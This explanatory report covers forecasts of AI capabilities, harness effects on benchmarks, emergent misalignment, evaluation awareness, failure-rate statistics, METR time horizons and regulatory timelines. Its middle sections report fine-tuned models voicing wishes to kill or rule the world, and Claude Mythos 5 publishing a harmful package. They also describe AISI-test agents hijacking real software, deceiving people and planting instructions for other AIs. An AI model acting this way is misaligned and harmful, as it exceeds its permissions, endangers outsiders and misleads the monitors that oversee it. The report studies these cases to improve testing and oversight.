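The FrontierMath forecast is less remarkable than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the record from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, leaving some participants less of the rise to predict. On the prediction site Metaculus, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024) shows an early median of 65.7% from 15 forecasters. That was much too high, and even their lower quartile, 52%, was above the result. A later Metaculus estimate was 42.4%.

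The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was also too high, perhaps because some of the benchmark's problems were faulty. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, doubted that these had held scores down. The Decoder, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, later reported that OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those roughly 82 problems, out of 500 in the benchmark, are enough to keep an excellent model well below 90%.

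The same group did worse on dangerous skills. Its median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. It also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" in 2025, which OpenAI did. Many participants thought that models would struggle to invent new threats, and overlooked how much models might help a beginner with known ones. But the rating is OpenAI's own judgement, and companies were adding safeguards that year because they couldn't rule out such help. The forecasters may therefore have misjudged how cautious OpenAI would be, as well as what its models could do.

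Forecasters underestimated some of AI's effects on society and overestimated others. Three leading AI companies had combined annualised revenue of $30.4 billion at the end of the year, almost double the forecast of $16 billion. About 0.6% of Americans named computers or technology as the country's most important problem, compared with a forecast of 2%.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI keeps the hardest FrontierMath problems in a separate set, Tier 4. When it launched the set in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%, later that year. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that Astra later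 solved the only problem no AI system had solved, and that Epoch considers the set exhausted.

Few people foresaw this. Traders on a small play-money Manifold market, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, thought the best score by the end of 2026 would most likely be 60–70%, and gave a score of 90% or more a 4% chance.

The last two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A wrong answer key makes a correct solution count as a failure, so the older scores were probably too low. If, in the extreme case, 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were impossible to score on, GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would amount to about 65% of the sound problems, and the 5% from July 2025 to about 9%. Corrections could explain a good part of the last increase, but very little of the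 rise over the full 14 months.

OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4, along with their solutions. If that access had inflated its scores, its models should do worse on the problems Epoch withheld. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55% on the withheld problems and 25% on the others, although the difference could be chance and is not direct evidence about Astra.

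### The software around the model

A forecast about a model can also fail because people change the software around it. This software, called a harness, passes information to the model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The harness can matter a lot on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. People can solve all of them.

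ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it carries forward only the notes that Astra writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses a long history instead of losing it.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
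| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

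OpenAI had already seen this effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

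These differences make it easy to exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% on that same harness. That is still a very large gain between two successive models, and GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.4%.

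ARC Prize, which designed the test, had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even in games the systems could solve. But with the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels.

A standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because every model works under the same conditions. Testers who want to find out whether a model is dangerous should use the best harness available, since an attacker would. A low score with a poor harness shows only that the model failed with that harness. Users can improve a harness after a model's release, so the model's abilities can grow without new training. Forecasts based only on computing power or model size will miss these gains.

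### Which forecasts are good enough to prepare on

The direction of progress is the safest basis for planning. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow or stop before 2030 for lack of data or energy, or speed up sharply if AI systems accelerate AI research. Even if progress levelled off, models would keep the abilities they already had, so a government's preparations for those abilities would not be entirely wasted.

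Planners can use rough forecasts of when AI will reach a given score on a well-defined test about a year ahead, provided they allow for errors of 10 or 20 points and expect progress to come earlier than forecast more often than later. Forecasts over several years are much less reliable. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a quarter of experts gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30%.

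Forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary even more widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying each by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. An agency that needs ten years to prepare and accepts a 20% risk of being late should therefore start in 2029. Starting in 2040, ten years before the conditional median date of 2050, would double that risk.

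In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so choosing forecasters by their record doesn't resolve the disagreement about those risks. Prominent forecasters also change their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that three researchers behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, moved their forecast dates for AGI later during 2025. Two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026.

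AI systems may soon take over some forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best systems now roughly match superforecasters on that benchmark, although *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that human professionals still lead individual AI systems on another leaderboard. Parity would make forecasts cheaper and more frequent, but it would not guarantee good forecasts of AI progress, which superforecasters have badly underestimated.

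Governments would most like to have forecasts of specific dangerous skills, but these are the least reliable. They can help a government decide which skills to test for and which defences to start on, but they are too unreliable to justify postponing the tests or the defences until a predicted date. Regular tests with strong harnesses give better warning, because they can detect partial success before a model can complete an attack. Even then, the next model may make all the remaining progress at once, as Astra nearly did on ARC-AGI-3. Forecasters also have no scores to extrapolate for a skill that nobody has thought to test.

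## Predicting how a model will behave once it is in use

Tests of ability show what a model can do when someone sets it up well. A bank or hospital that wants to use a model also needs to know how it will behave from day to day, including in situations the testers never tried. That behaviour can be surprising because training on one subject can change how a model acts on others, the same model can act differently each time it attempts the same task, and real use can differ from the tests.

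### Training that changes more than developers intended

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a narrow set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. According to Drake and Eberstadt's *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), nothing in the examples mentioned the flaws or stated a harmful intent. Betley and colleagues then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. In some answers, the model said it was willing to kill people or wanted to take over the world. Training on secure code did not have this effect, which Betley and colleagues named "emergent misalignment".

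Drake and Eberstadt put the rate of such answers at roughly 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and 4.7% for an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. But the 20% comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives a rate of 6% on the 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide to how often the effect appears, though it is still high for behaviour that none of the training examples contained.

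Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open-weight models. Only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both trials. The misalignment appeared late, after a model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the new skill. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore call it an avoidable result of too much training. But to know when to stop, a developer has to test the model's behaviour outside coding at several points during training, and a company that only wants a better coding assistant may not think to do so.

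The training method also affects how often a model gives misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the insecure code. When they trained only a small set of added weights, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they retrained all the weights. But retraining all the weights on bad medical advice produced misaligned answers more than 20% of the time, so neither method is safe in general.

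The leading explanation comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers found that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as training on insecure code. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to separate the model's internal activity into many features, some of which match recognisable concepts, and compared these features before and after fine-tuning.

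One feature, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pre-training, including villains. Because a villain is more likely than an honest programmer to write insecure code, training on such code would make the model imitate villains more in other ways too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text linked to similar features in four open-weight models, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

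This makes the behaviour less mysterious and partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. But the explanation doesn't yet offer a reliable way to prevent the behaviour. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the harmful persona while training it on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%.

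### Differences between runs of the same task

The software that runs a language model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones, so the same request can lead to different answers. An AI agent that makes a different choice early in a task may reach a very different result.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from this inconsistency. They used a standard formula from statistics:

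error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, so it captures mistakes the model makes consistently. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average. Suppose an AI system should order 100 boxes. If it always orders 110, its bias is 10 and its variance is zero, so its mean squared error is 100. If it orders 90 half the time and 110 the other half, its average is correct and the error of 100 is all variance. If it orders 100 half the time and 120 the other half, the squared bias and the variance each contribute 100 to the error.

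Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, when every mistake is consistent, to 1, when no mistake is consistent. For multiple-choice questions, they used a measure of the difference between probability distributions instead of squared distances, but the split works the same way.

The researchers gave each question to a model at least 30 times. The models included Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions and software repairs. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Hard questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Variance again made up a larger share of the error in the long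 attempts, although they were about as accurate as the short ones.

The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

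A larger model can be more incoherent and still make fewer erratic mistakes, because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. If total error falls from 40 to 10 while that share rises from 50% to 70%, the error from variance falls from 20 to 7. As incoherence rises, though, the errors that remain in better models may be hard to anticipate one by one.

Averaging several attempts makes the result more predictable, because the average of 32 independent answers has one thirty-second the variance of a single answer. This works for an exam question, but not for an agent that has to make a payment or delete a file, because it can't take the action 32 times and average the results.

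Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure of incoherence supports this less strongly than it seems to. Suppose a model commits a harmful act with probability *p* in a given situation. With squared errors, the total error is *p*, the squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Incoherence is the variance's share of the total error, or 1 − *p*, so rare failures score as highly incoherent whatever happens within each one. An agent that commits fraud in 1% of its attempts would have an incoherence of 99%, even if it planned each fraud carefully.

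The experiments also used models from 2025 and tasks with clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues warn that consistent errors could dominate when developers have given a model the wrong objective. Some failures of newer models have been persistent and fairly repeatable.

### When tests differ from real use

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. By July 2026, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), agreed by more than 100 contributors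 from 13 countries, listed evaluation awareness among the behaviours that now make safety testing difficult in practice.

Researchers can look for signs that a model recognizes a test in the reasoning it writes before it answers, but models don't write down everything that influences them. A measured rate of 20.6% could therefore be too low. But a model that mentions being tested may still behave as it would have anyway.

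A model that makes the opposite mistake and treats the real world as a test may also do real damage. Anthropic has disclosed four such incidents, all in exercises where a Claude model had to break into a simulated computer network and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

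In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. But when Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system. Anthropic also edited the record to make it more obvious that the surroundings were real, but this didn't meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic describes this as reasoning biased in favour of continuing the task.

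Another model, which Anthropic had built for internal research, stopped its attack once it had identified the target as real, but in most of Anthropic's re-runs it carried on. Someone who had seen only the original run would have greatly overestimated how reliably the model would stop.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience in July 2026, the same month that OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise, with seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. The public cannot use the models in this form.

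In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not approved. They tried to get malicious code into publicly used software, to trick real people into helping, and to plant instructions for other AI systems. One agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The most serious attempts failed, in one case because a maintainer of the software rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm.

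| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 crossed the line in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, so they aren't independent failures. The other five models never crossed the line, but they had only 44 runs among them, or about nine each, so their results are weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

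The conditions contributed to the behaviour. Some runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to think it couldn't solve the exercise by permitted means, and AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But AISI notes that agents sometimes acted this way even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution. AISI had allowed internet access because the risk seemed acceptable with earlier models, and it concedes that it was too slow to revisit that judgement.

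AISI can't yet tell what the agents believed was real. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one agent wrote that the public website it was using was probably genuine, but treated the people it found there as part of the exercise. If a model can hold both views at once, there may be no simple answer to whether it "knew" it was in a test.

### What a clean test record can establish

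Testers would like to use results like these to estimate a failure rate. Yampolskiy's proof of unpredictability does not rule out such statistical estimates, but they require many tests when failures are rare.

If a model fails each test independently with probability *p*, its chance of passing all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 3,000 tests and a failure rate of 0.1%, that chance is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher failure rate makes it smaller. Statisticians therefore call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 tests without a failure. For any large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*.

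A failure rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, because 0.1% is only the highest rate that fits the results reasonably well. But a model can often pass every test even when its failure rate isn't negligible. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure, and would fail about 100 times in a million uses.

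Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and even that may not be enough for a very popular product. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each of them made only one request, a failure rate of one in a million would still mean 700 failures a week. Those failures would matter far more if they were attacks on hospital computers than if they were badly worded recipes.

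Evaluation awareness weakens the bound. If a model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in them regardless of how it would behave in use, only the other 300 of the 3,000 tests are evidence of how it will behave in use, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises all of them, a clean record is no evidence of how it will behave in use.

The calculation also assumes that tests contain the same mix of situations as real use. Anthropic's incidents show how much the failure rate depends on that mix. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. A fourth incident, involving one run, was outside the set searched. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases as serious, which leaves seven bad runs, or about one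 in 69 million. But when Anthropic built an exercise that no one could solve within the stated limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

These rates differ so much because they describe different situations. In most of the 481 million transcripts, a model had no opportunity to attack a real system, so they are weak evidence of what it would do if it had the opportunity. The 80% rate applies only to one model in an unusual trap, without the normal safeguards.

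Suppose 999 in 1,000 uses are ordinary and a model never fails in them, while the remaining one resembles the trap, where the model fails 80% of the time. A million uses would produce 800 failures. A tester who ran three million ordinary tests would see no failures and would calculate an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate. More tests of the same kind can't correct this error, so testers also have to vary the situations, and they can only include those they think of. Anthropic says it had never tested a model with an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one.

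### Regular behaviour and early warnings

Most behaviour is much more regular than these incidents might suggest. AISI reports that the overwhelming majority of its 122 runs went as intended, even though it had removed safeguards and set a task that invites aggressive behaviour. Bad behaviour also follows patterns. Wang and colleagues found that the same internal feature separated misaligned models from normal ones for every kind of bad advice they tried. They also found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove almost all the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

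Failures can become quite predictable once someone knows what triggers them. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) describes Anthropic's later reconstruction of the most serious AISI run. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of attempts, but in only 13% when researchers inserted remarks about the risk to real people into its earlier reasoning. Once the model had begun an attack, it abandoned it without prompting in only 2% of cases. Newer models began attacks in 0% to 13% of attempts. These figures come from a minor news outlet's account of the company's own experiments, but they suggest that a warning works far better at the start than halfway through.

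Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, may reveal some problems before they show in behaviour. Wang and colleagues mixed varying amounts of insecure code or bad health advice into otherwise good training data. When only 5% of the data was bad, the models still scored 0% on tests of misalignment, but the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active. Models trained on a larger share of bad data gave misaligned answers. A developer watching that feature would have had a warning before ordinary tests detected the problem.

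But the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for and had questions that provoked it. They say finding unknown problems would be harder, and that more extensive training might require different tools. Anthropic also got only weak evidence from interpretability about whether Mythos 5's statements about being in a simulation matched its internal state.

Monitoring doesn't require anyone to predict a failure exactly, because a monitor watches what the system does and can block an action or alert a person. When Anthropic checked its monitors against its three main incidents, it found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three and those in its coding product would have blocked two. Newer monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation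 misled them too. A monitor that relies on the model's own account can therefore fail when that account is wrong.

The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the exercise, and its general security system did not raise the alarm until 28 July, when data left through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

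Rare failures also make alarms hard to act on, because false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless uses. If a model fails once in 1,000 uses, a million uses will produce 990 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about one alarm in 11 is correct. That may be acceptable if an alarm only pauses an agent before it publishes software, but it would be much harder to justify if each alarm cut off a customer or called out an emergency team.

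Gradual release gives developers evidence from real use. If a small group of users makes 30,000 requests without a failure, and monitoring would have caught one, the upper bound on the failure rate for that group is 0.01%. Later users may still behave differently, especially if some are criminals. The method also relies on people noticing failures after they happen, so it is useful mainly when the damage can be repaired.

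## Whether AI capabilities are outpacing the rules and institutions meant to manage them

Tests and monitors protect people only if someone has the authority to require them and to act on the results. Many people doubt that governments can establish that authority as fast as AI changes. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warn that operators of US critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. Others say that models are improving faster than legislators can write laws, though either claim could be true without the other.

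The dispute involves four speeds: how quickly AI models become able to do harder tasks, how quickly people and organisations adopt them, how quickly harm from accidents and attacks grows, and how quickly governments, courts and independent testers notice a problem and put a working safeguard in place.

The speeds of AI progress and lawmaking have no common unit, so it means little to say that AI moves ten times faster than the law. But the time each takes can be compared. Institutions are too slow if, after a clear warning, serious damage comes before a working safeguard. Suppose the safeguard is a law that takes three years. It is a year late if the damage comes two years after the warning, but two years early if the damage depends on firms adopting the technology and they take five years to do so.

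### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at the University of Aston, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why societies find new technologies so hard to control. His dilemma has two premises:

1. People cannot easily predict a technology's effects until developers have worked it out extensively and many people use it.
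2. By then the technology is entrenched, and changing it is expensive, difficult and slow.

When a technology is still easy to control, people don't yet know what about it needs controlling, and by the time they find out, it has become hard to change. This doesn't mean societies must always act too late, because people may learn enough before the technology becomes entrenched.

Advanced AI is only partly unpredictable. Forecasters have missed important abilities, but Bernardi and colleagues described AI-assisted spear phishing in 2024, before the FBI had published any count of AI-assisted crime. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, but developers have more control over models that stay on their own servers.

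Organisations can still become dependent on such a model by building their work around it. Pendleton and colleagues compare AI with the internet connections that utilities began adding to their systems in the 1990s, which have exposed them to cyberattacks ever since. In an essay on AI as "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example of controls that worked despite coming late. Automated trading was already well established when it apparently contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in US share prices. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading.

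Collingridge recommended small, flexible steps, so that people learn quickly and mistakes do little damage. This works only if there is time to learn between steps. Writers on technology law call a shortage of this time the pacing problem. Larry Downes described it in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) as technology changing exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally.

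Even a slow technology could create Collingridge's dilemma if its effects stayed hidden until everyone depended on it. The pacing problem, by contrast, depends on how fast a technology changes relative to the law, and it affects some laws far more than others. Fraud is illegal whatever tool the criminal uses, so legislators don't have to rewrite the law for each new model. But a rule that sets a test for a particular kind of model may need revising within a year or two.

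### METR's time horizons

The best-known evidence that AI capabilities grow exponentially comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. AI agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their results, which has the form

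*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *P* is the agent's chance of completing it, and *k* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the agent's chance is one half. If *k* were 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon would have a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task. The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

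Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the horizon of GPT-4, from March 2023, as 4 minutes. GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. How fast this growth is depends on where the measurement starts. In January 2026, METR (2026) published three doubling times, which imply very different growth over three years:

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth in three years |
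| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 48-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 330-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 5,000-fold |

METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 196 days, which it rounds up to seven months. At seven months per doubling, that length grows about 35-fold in three years. Later estimates put the recent doubling time close to four months, and a doubling time of four months would mean 512-fold growth over the same period.

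A major law can realistically take three years to enact. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. If a model can now do tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, 512-fold growth over three years would extend that to about ten years of work, and 35-fold growth would extend it to about eight months. Both estimates assume that the trend continues for another three years, which is not guaranteed.

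The doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

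The same multiple can also represent very different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid growth since 2024, when OpenAI's GPT-4o had a horizon of only about five minutes.

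METR has struggled to keep its tests hard enough for the best models. A model's horizon is hard to measure unless the model fails some of the tasks, and the best models were failing too few. In January 2026, METR increased its number of long tasks from 14 to 31, but on 8 May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. If horizons double every four months, doubling the length of the tasks keeps a test useful for only four more months.

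On 20 November METR published an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double ten times in three years, a 1,024-fold increase.

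The longer tasks have not fully solved the measurement problem. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Progress is clearest on tasks whose results a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, which takes judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

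Capabilities could grow even faster if AI models help to build their successors. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their estimate that the company's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers attribute most of the acceleration to AI.

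Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Either they overestimated the benefit, or most of it did not lead to better models. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### Why task length does not measure danger

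A model that can do tasks 512 times as long isn't 512 times as dangerous. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score the results. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that mistakes are penalized in very few of them and that none involve cooperating or competing with others, as real work often does. METR acknowledges these limits and expects the length of tasks a model can do to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

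OpenAI's records of its own research show how much AI agents' performance depends on the setting. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the company's agents completed 46% of such tasks without human intervention in October 2026. METR's tests, by contrast, suggest that agents succeed about half the time on tasks that take a working week. Naam uses data of this kind in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real workplaces.

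The same records still show rapid improvement. In March, agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, they completed 35% of tasks twice as long, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. But Naam points out that between June and October, the length of task they could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. An employer who can't check every result needs at least that level of reliability.

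Task length can also understate a danger. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, which is sensible when measuring difficulty. But a criminal may make money by repeating a short task, such as sending thousands of emails that would each take a person a few minutes to write. He can also tolerate a 50% success rate if he can easily try again, whereas a hospital can't. The damage a capability does depends on who can obtain it, what they want and how well their targets are protected, and the time horizon measures none of these.

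### When the rules take effect

Several important rules for AI will take effect only in the next two years:

| Measure | What it covers | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Internal controls and outside auditors at six companies, all voluntary | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports from large AI developers | 1 January 2027 |
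| EU high-risk duties, uses | AI in sensitive areas such as hiring and lending | 2 December 2027 |
| Illinois's audit requirement | Audits of AI developers | 2028 |
| EU high-risk duties, products | AI built into products that already need safety approval | 2 August 2028 |

The EU postponed its duties for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the law. Over 16 months, a quantity that doubles every four months grows 16-fold, and one that doubles every seven months grows about fivefold.

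This delay is weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities than it first appears, because the postponed duties mainly cover how organisations use AI, not what new models can do. The EU's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026. Legislatures can also move faster than the EU did. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about 18 months before it takes effect. But a four-month doubling time still produces 23-fold growth over those 18 months.

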